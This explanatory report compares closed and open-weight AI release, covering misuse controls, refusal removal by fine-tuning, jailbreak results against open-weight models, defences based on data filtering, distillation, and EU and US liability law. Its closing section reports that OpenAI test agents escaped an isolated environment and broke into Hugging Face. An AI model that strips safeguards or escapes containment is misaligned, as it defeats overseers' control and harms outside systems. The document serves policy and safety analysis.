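# How release restrictions shift risk between closed AI developers and open-weight releasers

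## What are the ways to release a model, and what risks come with them?

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a comparatively small amount of code that runs it. During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time over an enormous body of text, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of producing the file at hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models, but copying it costs almost nothing.

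When developers release a model, they decide who may use it and whether those users get its weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests and receives answers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Several arrangements fall between these two, and each one gives a different set of people the power to prevent harm.

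Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, accounts for much of the difference. A clinic can fine-tune a general model to write medical notes, and a university can adapt one to a minority language the original developer neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) point out in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that it can make a model safer or less safe, depending on who does it and why.

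Safeguards are measures that developers take against misuse. Some are trained into the model, such as refusing requests for help with a nerve agent. Others run on the developer's machines, such as filters that screen requests and answers, account monitoring, and bans. A downloaded model does not include the second kind, and fine-tuning can remove the trained refusals.

### Open weights and open source

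Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, extended it to AI by requiring developers to also release the training code and enough detail about the training data for others to build a similar system. Most releases include the weights but not the training code or data details. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licence conditions and with code for running the model but not for training it.

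Someone who has only the weights can run, alter and share a model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. This seriously limits transparency but hardly reduces the risk of misuse, because the weights are what a person needs to change how the model behaves. Licence terms also do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Llama models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it.

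### The release routes

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the generative systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues count seven, partly because developers now sell fine-tuning as a separate service from ordinary queries. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the American AI company Thinking Machines published in July 2026 after releasing two models, adds access for vetted outsiders. Combining these schemes gives six practical ways to release a model.

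| Route | What a user can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; only the developer's staff use the model | Everything, including keeping the model secret |
| Selected partners | Chosen organisations send requests, often for an agreed purpose such as finding security flaws | Pick the partners, watch their use, end access |
| Monitored public service | Anyone with an account sends requests, through an app or from their own software | Filter, monitor, limit volume, ban accounts, change or retire the model |
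| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers train a version on their own data and use it, without receiving the original weights | Monitor training and use, keep filters running, end access |
| Weights for vetted users | Approved people run, inspect and alter the model on their own machines | Choose the recipients and hold them to an agreement |
| Open weights | Anyone runs, inspects, alters and passes on the model, in private | Publish a better version, which people may or may not adopt |

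A developer can move down this table over time. Doing so deliberately, with a decision at each step, is called staged release. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. The Chinese company Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 in 2026, then widened access, then published the weights. A developer cannot move back up the table once the weights are out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk.

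Sharing weights only with vetted users is the release route most prone to leaks, though it looks like a compromise between open and closed release. Solaiman judged gated downloads technically unreliable because the releasing organisation cannot see whether a recipient forwards the file, and researchers tend to share within their own circles. Gating still makes the weights harder to get. Weights can also leak before a developer plans to publish them. Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, and by Solaiman's account they leaked twelve days after the hosted release.

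One company may use several of these routes, so "closed developer" and "open-weight releaser" describe a company's role with a given model. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines put the full weights of its model Inkling on Hugging Face, the largest public library of model weights, while selling fine-tuning of the same model on its own platform, Tinker. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, published two open-weight models in August 2025.

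Not everyone can run a model whose weights have been published. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated the hardware needed to run two large open-weight models locally. Even when compressed, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, needed at least eight high-end processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth. Small models derived from DeepSeek's reasoning model would run on a personal computer but were less capable. The largest open-weight models have since grown. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, roughly seven times as many as that Llama model. Many users of the biggest open-weight models will therefore pay a company to run them, and that company can watch for misuse much as a closed developer does, though a well-funded attacker can avoid this monitoring by buying the hardware.

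### Who is involved, and what it means to bear a risk

Srikumar and colleagues mapped the chain from chip makers to end users after a workshop in April 2024. Six parties matter most here. The closed developer and the open-weight releaser make the models. A downstream modifier changes a published model and uses it or passes it on. A hosting company stores model files for download, runs models for customers, or does both. The user types the request or builds the model into a product. Third parties are affected by a model they never chose, such as a patient whose doctor relies on it or a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image.

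One company often trains a closed model, hosts it, offers fine-tuning and runs the app. Srikumar and colleagues observe that this may simplify accountability but also centralises control and lets outsiders see less. With an open-weight model, these jobs can fall to separate organisations in different countries, with different incentives and sometimes no contact with each other.

"Bearing the risk" of a release can mean being able to prevent the harm, suffering it, or paying for it through a court judgment, a fine or lost customers. These often fall to different parties, as they do with a fake sexual image, where Srikumar and colleagues trace who could have stepped in. The model's maker can screen its training data for sexual and abusive material. A downstream modifier can add content filters, or can tune the model to make such images. A hosting company can refuse to carry a version tuned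 that way, an app developer can build in detection and reporting, and a social media platform can limit the spread. All five could have prevented some of the harm, but the person in the picture suffers it. Whether anybody pays is uncertain, since the user may be anonymous and the others can blame one another.

If the same person makes the image with a closed model, the victim is no better off, but one company had the request on its servers, could have blocked it, and has its name on the service. The release route therefore readily shifts who can prevent the harm and who pays for it. The harm itself still falls largely on outsiders, though the release route affects how often it happens and how severe it is. Opinion on who should be responsible was split early on. Solaiman cites a survey of language-technology researchers in which about half said developers should be ethically responsible for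 downstream misuse of a system they had made public.

### The risks that move

Misuse attracts the most attention, and computer security shows why. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. It gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare defences. Such abilities are dual-use because a defender who wants to patch a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both need to find it first. A closed developer can try to tell the two apart by monitoring accounts, but an open-weight releaser cannot, so prevention falls to hosting companies and whoever runs the software under attack. This difference is one of degree, since users also talk closed models out of their refusals, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers have overridden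 safeguards through hosted fine-tuning.

Models also cause unintended harm when they give wrong answers or take actions in a customer's systems that the customer never asked for. Fine-tuning can accidentally add to this, because training on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. The developer of a closed model can correct a flaw for all customers at once, but an open-weight releaser can only publish a corrected version, and each downstream modifier decides whether to adopt it. Tse and colleagues don't list accidents in which people lose control of an AI system altogether, because they say there is no substantial evidence that open weights make this risk worse. They plan to add it if such evidence appears.

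The risk of a model being withdrawn falls mostly on the customers of closed developers. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's public schedule for retiring models, customers get at least six months' notice for a generally available model, three for a specialised variant and perhaps two weeks for a preview, or less if safety or compliance concerns require it. These retirements are mostly routine, but a withdrawal forced by a regulator or a safety failure would affect customers in the same way and give them less time to prepare. Customers who have fine-tuned a model are even more exposed, because their version stops working when OpenAI retires the base model. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, which protects businesses that depend on it but leaves the public without this remedy if the model turns out to be dangerous.

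Legal claims follow these other harms, and who must answer them when a downstream modifier has changed the model is unsettled.

Closed developers risk losing business to open models, and by late 2026 some customers had begun to move work to them. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet that draws on the Financial Times, reports that the American telecoms company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year. The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI over the year. By July its spending was running at $10 million a year, and it has started to send some requests to open-weight models. But Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that such models were still far from the norm in business use that August, with many firms still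 experimenting. Closed developers have also responded with cheaper models. Speakers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* credited cheaper models from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with open ones, with holding their bills down.

Customers of a closed model risk depending on one supplier, who can raise prices, retire the model or enter their market. A software executive at SmartBear told Kulp that worry about a supplier becoming a competitor was one reason for testing open weights. Three providers account for roughly 88% of American companies' use of AI models through programming interfaces, according to Hrant Kostanyan in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Kostanyan works for Reflection, which builds open models, and so has a stake in the argument. Open weights reduce this dependence but don't end it, because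 a company that runs its own copy still needs processors and someone to publish the next model.

### What open weights offer

Privacy is probably the clearest benefit of open weights. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines, offline if necessary, so its records never reach another company. The user can also keep the same version for as long as they like.

Users can adapt an open-weight model further than a closed service usually permits, because they can alter any part of it. Thinking Machines maintains that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor users and cut them off. That may be right for many customers, but the company sells this service, and the benefits last only as long as the provider offers it. OpenAI, for example, closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new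 jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027.

Open-weight models are sometimes cheaper to use than closed ones, but not always. Solaiman and colleagues compared prices from early 2025. A million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost $1.10 from the open-weight DeepSeek v3 and $30 from OpenAI's closed GPT-4. But the open-weight Llama 3.1 cost $16, slightly more than the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $15. Open weights let several companies compete to host the same model, and heavy users can save money by buying hardware to run it themselves, but a large model is expensive to run whether or not its weights are open.

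Open releases also help competition among developers, because newcomers can build on what others have published. Thinking Machines, for example, used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. Communities that no large company serves can also build on open models, on a smaller scale.

Outside research may be the hardest benefit of open weights to replace, because some work on how models function requires looking at the weights. Thinking Machines credits such access for the discovery that trained refusals are shallow, in that researchers could remove them by suppressing a single direction in the model's internal activity. Open weights also help defenders. The team that won a US government contest in automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Still, access to weights does not by itself produce good safety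 research. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list sixteen unsolved technical problems, describe research on safety tools for these models as limited, and ask for openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

Whether these benefits outweigh the risks depends on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues say that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, and that even this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, cite that judgement without the condition about capability. For the strongest models, the dispute is about whether they meet that condition.

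## What control is lost when weights are published?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can limit misuse in six main ways: trained refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans, repairs and withdrawal. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats publication of the weights as the point where a developer loses the power to update filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down. The developer does lose these powers, but hosting companies, downstream modifiers and users can each take over part of the work of limiting misuse if they choose to. How much they can take over varies a good deal between controls.

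### The six controls

Refusals are the only one of the six controls that comes with the downloaded weights. Customers of a closed model cannot change them unless the developer sells fine-tuning. Anyone who trains the refusals out of a published model can also share the result, so others don't have to repeat the work. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A hosting company can decline to carry altered models, but nobody can restore the refusals in a copy on someone else's machine.

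Filters run separately from the model, so a closed developer can apply them to every customer and tighten them when someone finds a gap. An open-weight releaser can publish a filter with the model, and others can build their own. Thinking Machines mentions that OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight models into classifiers that judge content against a policy. Such filters are useful to a bank or a school that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but someone who wants harmful answers will run the model without them. Tse and colleagues note that the hidden marks that identify AI-generated images and text have the same weakness. A closed service can add them as it generates content, but the owner of a private copy can leave them out.

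A closed developer can monitor accounts over time and detect misuse that a filter on single requests would miss, such as a user requesting the parts of an attack one at a time over several weeks. Once the weights are published, a hosting company can monitor its own customers, but nobody sees what people do with the model on their own hardware, so the releaser can't count the misuse or trace an incident to a person.

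Account bans work for a closed developer because it decides who can use the model. A host can ban a customer too, but the customer can move to another host or download the weights. The releaser may keep some control over hosts through its licence. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires certain companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A releaser could use such agreements to require monitoring and bans. They would not cover a company that uses the model only internally, which Moonshot's licence exempts, or stop anyone who ignores licences.

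A fix to a published model, unlike a fix to a closed one, works only if users install it. Most users have good reason to install a fix for an ordinary flaw, such as a tendency to give wrong drug doses. But when a fix removes a dangerous ability, the people most likely to misuse that ability will keep the old version.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can, as a last resort, withdraw the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it returned to the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, one of its open-weight models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If hosts stop offering a published model, many people who lack the hardware to run it lose access, but anyone who already has a copy and can run it can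 keep using it.

### A danger discovered after a month

Suppose researchers discover, a month after a model's release, that it can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants. Neither the developer nor its testers had noticed this.

If the model is closed, the developer can act the same day. It can block requests about that software for every customer, search whatever logs it has kept for accounts that already made such requests, ban those accounts, and tell the software's makers what they obtained. It can keep the ability available to a few vetted security teams to find and fix the flaws. Over the following weeks, it can retrain the model, or withdraw it if the filters miss too many requests. It cannot take back attack code the model has already written, and a broad filter will also block engineers' legitimate questions.

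If the weights are public, the releaser can also warn the software's makers. It can ask hosts to filter or drop the model, ask libraries to take down the files, publish a retrained version, and hold back its next model, but it fully controls only the last of these. It has no record of who used the ability in private during the first month. A public warning also tells everyone with a copy what that copy can do, whereas a closed developer can block the ability before announcing it. Most of the remaining work falls to the software's makers and the plants, because only fixing the vulnerable software helps against every copy.

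Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is a partial parallel from 2026. The company delayed publishing the weights because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On 17 September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The developer of a closed model could use such a finding to fix the model. Z.AI could fix its next model, but it could not change the copies that people already had.

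### How well refusals hold

Fasano and colleagues tried the same techniques on Anthropic's own Claude models, with safeguards running, and none succeeded. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and the comparison is between a model that anyone can run without safeguards and a service with layers of protection. It is therefore a poor measure of which company trains better refusals, but it fairly represents what an attacker would face in each case, because the protections around a hosted model don't come with downloaded weights.

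Government testers have found much the same weakness in other open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that safeguards largely did not impede its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past those refusals with little effort. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, from the same month, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software or to break into a simulated company network.

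These results mostly concern refusals that were weak to begin with. A releaser could train stronger ones, which would probably make some difference for a casual user who runs the model unmodified. But the evidence on whether strong refusals would survive deliberate tampering is also discouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make models resist tampering and found that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, far less than the original training, could consistently undo them. Thinking Machines now assumes that refusals will not last, and it tested versions without them before publishing its own weights.

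This is likely because refusal training teaches a model to decline requests without removing the underlying knowledge, which becomes available again once the model stops declining. Several groups have therefore tried to build models that never acquire the dangerous knowledge, which would leave anyone who later modifies them with much less to recover.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

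O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of this idea. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that could bear on weapons. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. A milder filter, used for the last phase of training, kept the flagged documents that a small language model classified as harmless. Filtering of this kind added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

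The researchers then asked the models questions about dual-use biology from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but contains little of it. A model can score 46% on the test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder version, and their general knowledge showed no decline.

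The filtered models also resisted tampering through up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not weaken the protection either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a finished model processes dangerous subjects. This is an advantage for open weights because many people who modify the models have no bad intentions and would otherwise damage the safeguard by accident.

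Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given the scientific abstract that contained each answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. This is somewhat reassuring for simple facts, but less so for problems where the hard part is understanding what one has found.

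It is also uncertain how far the result extends to the models that cause most concern. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in this experiment. The tampering runs took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so they are weak evidence of what a government could do with more. The test measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what a weapon-maker would need. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, cite another team that found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. Thinking Machines adds that a capable model might reconstruct the filtered knowledge on its own.

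Filtering also imposes the same limits on everyone. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument", because a developer that wants one version with advanced virology and another without has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), from the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a method that avoids this by adding a small removable module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, most of the learning goes into the virology modules, and the shared weights change less or not at all. Deleting those modules removes most of what the model learned about virology. A developer could publish the weights without the sensitive modules and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted laboratories.

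Roland and colleagues tested deleting modules from a model with 800 million weights, covering four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deletion worked nearly as well as never training on the material, and it held up well against malicious fine-tuning. When a method that tried to remove the knowledge after training was put through the same fine-tuning, nearly all of the ability came back. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, larger models fell further behind unrestricted models of the same size on the deleted subject. But they still knew more about that subject in absolute terms than smaller models did, which matters more to someone worried about misuse. The research is preliminary. Anthropic had not applied it to its production models by July 2026, and the researchers list getting such a model to follow instructions as an open problem.

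Computer security is a harder case than biology because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. Moonshot provided a rare measurement in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training text and to security exercises in the later stage, where the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything, using an in-house test in which the model must exploit recently disclosed flaws to take control of real software, such as the Linux kernel.

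The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores on the same test of 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash. So the removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. The removal also kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, in line with Moonshot's stated aim of not using open weights to push the limits of hacking ability.

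The effect may be modest partly because the removal came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. The other likely reason is that general programming skill gives a model most of what it needs for hacking, in which case earlier filtering would not help much either. Moonshot's comparison can't separate the two. It also measures only the model as released, and someone modifying it later could try to train the missing material back in.

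### Closed models fail too

Closed developers also lose control of their models, so defenders of open weights can fairly ask how much the extra controls are worth. Users get past the refusals, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning defeats safeguards used the closed developers' own services. An intruder could also steal the weights, which would leave a closed developer in much the same position as an open-weight releaser.

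Distillation is a slower kind of leak, in which one model is trained on another's answers and picks up some of its abilities. The copier needs a great many answers but not the original weights, and decides what safeguards the copy will have. According to The Decoder, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using the best answers from Anthropic's model Fable to improve Kimi K3. Forkast reports that Anthropic had earlier made public accusations involving about 24,000 accounts. If the allegation against Moonshot is true, anyone can now download some of what Anthropic kept behind its filters.

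It is hard to say how much capability leaks through distillation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American models, though not level with them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stricter rules on distillation. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is consistent with incomplete copying. K3 did not achieve full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. If a closed developer filters out hacking requests, a copier has little to learn from in that area. That might explain the gap, but so might a lack of security training at Moonshot. Either way, the gap did not protect anyone for long, because K3.1 Pro did much better on Moonshot's own test three months later.

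A closed developer can still respond after most of these failures. It can spot an account sending suspicious requests, close it, and change the filter that let the requests through, so the next attacker has to find a new way in. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model has to succeed only once, and everyone who downloads the altered version benefits. Distillation falls between the two. The copier needs a large volume of answers, which the closed developer can detect and cut off, but once the copy exists, the developer has no more control over it than over any other company's model.

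This advantage depends on the closed developer watching its accounts and acting on what it sees, and outsiders can rarely check whether it does. The advantage also shrinks as open-weight models catch up, because an attacker banned by Anthropic or OpenAI can download a model that is nearly as good. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months.

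## Who is legally answerable when a released model does harm?

A person harmed with the help of an AI model can usually try to sue for negligence or product liability. For negligence, the victim has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. For product liability, the victim has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Under the strict form of the rule, they don't have to show that anyone was careless. Both doctrines are long settled, but courts have had few chances to apply them to model weights.

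The legal case is simplest against the user. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers is liable for the damage whatever software they used, and a clinic that passes on a model's drug doses without checking them can be liable for negligence. But attackers are hard to find and often have little money, so victims will look for someone further up the supply chain who could have prevented the harm.

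### Negligence

A closed developer is more exposed than an open-weight releaser to claims that it negligently failed to prevent harm, because it can intervene at any time and often knows that something is wrong. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes one such case. The plaintiff says she reported a dangerous user to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Police later arrested the man, and he faced four felony counts. She is suing for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Proving that OpenAI received her warning would make it much easier to show that the company could have foreseen the harm and acted. An open-weight releaser has no accounts to restrict and would rarely receive such a report. A developer that cared only about lawsuits might therefore prefer to have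 less power to intervene.

An open-weight releaser's carelessness would lie mostly in the decision to publish. A court could ask whether the company tested the model properly and whether a reasonable developer would have released it. Causation is the hardest part to prove, because American courts often treat a deliberate crime by someone else as breaking the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. They generally don't do so when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, so a releaser whose own tests showed that its model could take over company networks would be in a weak position. It could still argue that the attacker would have succeeded with another model. If several equally capable models were already available for download, the victim might struggle to show that this release made a difference.

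A downstream modifier who trains out a model's refusals and shares the result would struggle to argue that the danger was accidental, but may be anonymous. A host that only stores files probably has little liability until someone tells it that a particular file is dangerous. In the United States, it would also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over material that others post. Courts have not tested whether Section 230 covers model weights. A host that runs the model for paying customers faces much the same legal risk as a closed developer.

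American product liability law is even less certain. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that Florida's ten claims include two for negligence and two for product liability, and that the product liability claims depend on whether a court treats ChatGPT as a product. Even if a court ruled that a hosted chatbot is a product, that would not settle whether model weights released for free are one too.

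### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and explicitly counts software as a product. Under a correction published in May 2026, it covers products that reach the EU market, or first enter service there, after 8 December 2026. Earlier products, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and other models already on the market, remain under the old law, which left unclear whether software was a product. But a version of one of these models that someone substantially modifies and puts on the market after that date counts as a new product.

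Under the directive, a manufacturer must pay, without proof of carelessness, when its product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect and injures someone. Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for data used for work or property used only for work. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves. A hospital whose records an attacker destroyed would have no claim, though an injured patient might. The person in a fake sexual image could not claim for the loss of privacy but could perhaps claim for a medically recognised psychological injury.

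A closed developer does not avoid liability by keeping a model on its own servers, because the European Union directive's recitals, the explanatory passages before its binding articles, treat software as a product even when customers only reach it over a network. Closed access can lengthen the developer's liability, because a closed model never leaves its developer's control. A manufacturer is normally not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but it loses that defence when the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still within its control. According to the recitals, an open-weight releaser that supplies a fix should not be liable for harm caused by an owner's failure to install it.

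The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a volunteer group that posts a model and asks for nothing in return, and normally protects a non-profit. Uploading the files to a public repository does not by itself remove the protection. If a company builds the model into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for the model's defects.

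It is much less clear that the exclusion protects companies such as Meta or Moonshot. The recitals describe free and open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute, so a release with restrictive licence terms may not qualify. Supply is commercial if the releaser charges a price, but it can also be commercial when it is free of charge, for example if the releaser takes personal data for purposes other than improving the software. Giving away weights to attract customers to a paid service looks commercial too, but courts have not yet decided the point. A releaser might also argue that weights are not a product, because the directive does not cover information or "the mere source code of software". That argument seems weak, since a computer runs the weights to produce the model's behaviour, but courts have not tested it either.

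Even a commercial releaser has a good defence against some claims, and people harmed by a criminal's successful use of a model have a weaker claim than people harmed by its malfunction. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. The directive's recitals extend this to some misuse, such as by careless machine operators and children, but deliberate crime is very different from these examples. The directive also keeps a manufacturer fully liable when a third party exploits a security flaw in its product. A model that helps someone attack other software is a different case, unless a court decides that refusals anyone can remove are a defect.

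Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer under the directive. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, the change must raise the risk or create a new hazard, and it must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. Thinking Machines tested its model without refusals before publishing it, so it foresaw that people would remove them. Read literally, the second condition might therefore let someone who removes the refusals avoid becoming a manufacturer, though a court may well reject that reading. A hobbyist who shares an altered model for free, with no commercial purpose, is probably outside the directive anyway.

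Model hosts are liable only in narrow circumstances. Under the directive, an online marketplace is liable as a distributor only if it leads an average consumer to think that it supplies the product itself or controls the supplier, and also fails to name a responsible business in the EU within a month. A library that lists each model under its publisher's name would probably not be liable. This matters for models from China, because the directive lets victims pursue a foreign manufacturer's importer or authorised representative in the EU, and a model released as a free download may have neither.

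### When a modifier becomes a "provider"

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on AI companies before any harm happens, and most of these duties fall on a model's "provider". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider then has to document only the modification, including any new training data.

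The computing threshold is a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm across the EU), as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. Modifiers often can't find out how much computing the original training took. The law firm Freshfields notes that the threshold is then a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

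People who remove safeguards will almost never reach the Commission's threshold for training compute. The longest tampering runs by O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 0.05% as much compute as the original training, or about one six-hundredth of the threshold. Training out refusals usually takes less. The Commission set the threshold high to spare ordinary developers from regulation, and it does, but the amount of training someone did is a poor measure of how dangerous the resulting model is.

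The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines also don't apply to other EU laws, so a modifier far below the threshold could still be a manufacturer under the product liability directive. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that, under the Act itself, a modifier may also become the provider of a whole AI system if the change makes that system high-risk. This could happen to a company that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants, however little computing it uses.

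### What a licence can disclaim

Open licences commonly offer the software "as is", with no warranty and no liability for its makers. These terms can protect a releaser from claims by other businesses. If a company downloads a free model and loses money because the model's sales forecasts were wrong, the disclaimer will often defeat a claim against the releaser, depending on the applicable contract law.

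A liability disclaimer in a model's licence cannot bind a patient or a crime victim who never accepted the licence. For harm that the EU directive covers, the disclaimer has no effect even on a victim who did accept it, because no contract term can limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person. A long list of warnings does not make a defective product safe either. The directive does let a company that builds a small software maker's software into a product waive its right to recover compensation from that maker, but the victim can still sue either of them.

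A licence that forbids particular uses may give the releaser a claim against a user who breaks its terms, but it doesn't directly help the victim. A ban on developing cyberattacks could help a releaser argue that it never authorised an attack. It would also be evidence that the releaser had foreseen the danger.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model library. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. The harm came from inside a closed developer, so no decision about who may use a finished model would have prevented it.

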